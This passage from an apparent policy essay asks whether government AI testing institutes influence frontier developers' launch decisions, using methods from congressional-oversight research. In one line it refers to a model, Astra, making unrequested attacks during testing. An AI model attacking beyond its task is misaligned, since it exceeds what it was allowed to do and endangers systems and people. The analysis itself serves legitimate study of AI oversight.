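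So Weingast and Moran looked for other evidence, using a liberal campaign group's ratings to measure the political views of the Senate subcommittee that supervised the FTC. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's members were more sympathetic to consumer activism, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under consumer laws such as the Truth-in-Lending Act. The subcommittee's membership changed almost completely after the 1976 election, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The public clash between Congress and the FTC came in 1979, which suggested to them that new senators were reversing a policy their predecessors had wanted.

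Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of old student notes on their longer 1983 article, reports serious problems with the statistics and says they redid that part in 1986. Their approach is still valuable because it tested a prediction that could have failed, instead of counting hearings.

### Telling hidden influence from none

An obvious objection is that no record could count against this theory if a long list of refusals would prove that testers are powerful and an empty list would prove that developers fear them. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, made a related complaint about Bachrach and Baratz, arguing that the idea of a nondecision had not become a useful analytic tool and that it confused covert control with a general bias in how a community works. Wikisum's *Moe*, notes on a critique of work like Weingast and Moran's, summarises another version of the objection, which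 is that such theories show how control might work and then assume that it does.

The objection is right about any claim of influence that rests on an absence of refusals alone. It does not rule out influence that leaves other traces. Bachrach and Baratz answered that courts infer people's intentions from their conduct, and that researchers can do the same if they look closely enough. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, reports that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do, because of an implicit threat behind it. For frontier models, four kinds of evidence would help most:

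- **Dated drafts.** OpenAI's launch plans for GPT-5.6 from before and after its talks with officials would show what the talks changed.
- **Moved launch dates.** A date that a company recorded before officials contacted it would give the true length of a delay.
- **Test reports.** A report with its delivery date would show whether OpenAI knew about Astra's unrequested attacks before it launched the model, and what the institute advised.
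- **Testimony.** Staff and officials can explain why a plan changed, and a false statement to Congress or a court carries legal risk. Kessler's answers about the June order showed that testimony can still leave gaps.

These records could also disprove a claim of hidden influence. If the documents behind Anthropic's November pause covered only its classifiers and not officials' likely reaction, fear of another order would be a poor explanation for the pause.

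Researchers could also use Weingast and Moran's method to check whether developers changed their behavior when officials' wishes or powers changed. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving the American institute access after Trump ended the reporting duty in January 2025, so the duty was evidently not their only reason for cooperating.

The June order against Anthropic was a larger shock, and both companies held models back later in the year. But the Hugging Face breach and newer models' growing hacking ability could also explain some of that caution.

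The executive order's threshold covers hacking ability but not biology, which allows a sharper test. If developers mainly fear federal review, their caution should have increased more for hacking than for biology after June. If they are responding to danger, their caution in each field should match their own test results. The restrictions on Astra mostly concerned hacking, which fits both explanations, since OpenAI also had evidence that the model's hacking ability had grown. A model with a worrying biology result and an ordinary hacking result would separate the two explanations much better.

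### What others have written about the institutes' leverage

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) gives a bleak assessment of the British institute. It stresses that developers can end their cooperation at any time, leaving the institute with no recourse, and concludes that "Power runs entirely in the labs' favor". It adds that the institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. Inspect, the institute's testing software, gives nobody the authority to act on a bad result, but the paper considers it a partial safeguard because anyone can download it and it would survive a reorganisation.

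The paper is right about formal power, but "entirely" is too strong. OpenAI fixed flaws that the institute found, though it could have ignored them, and developers supply versions of their models that they would never sell. The paper also predates the American government's September request, which showed that the institute depends on that government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

CAISI made the case for voluntary testing when it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings. Specialists from across the government could take part and give feedback through a joint task force. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, said the agreements helped it "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment". These are real advantages,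 and a hostile regulator might struggle to get the same help from a company's engineers. They show that CAISI had access, but it gave no example of a launch that its findings had changed.

Tom's Hardware noted that the agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models. Companies that feared a mandatory system may have signed partly to show that a voluntary one could work. But the three agreements probably took longer than a day to negotiate, so the timing is weak evidence that the reports prompted them.

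Analysts quoted in a June report carried by Hindustan Times said that developers might adjust their launches to suit security officials, in effect predicting anticipated reactions. The leverage they described belonged to agencies that could slow a launch, not to CAISI.

Outside policy groups were still dissatisfied in the autumn. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued in September that frontier AI was exposing the limits of current testing and of American governance. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to CAISI's unpublished tests.

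*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could in time use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models. If the results did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. This would give testers' findings the legal force they now lack, but it might not produce many refusals. A regulator could keep a model off the market for months by repeatedly requesting more work, without ever recording a refusal. Anyone assessing such a system would therefore need to count those requests and measure how long each one delayed a launch.
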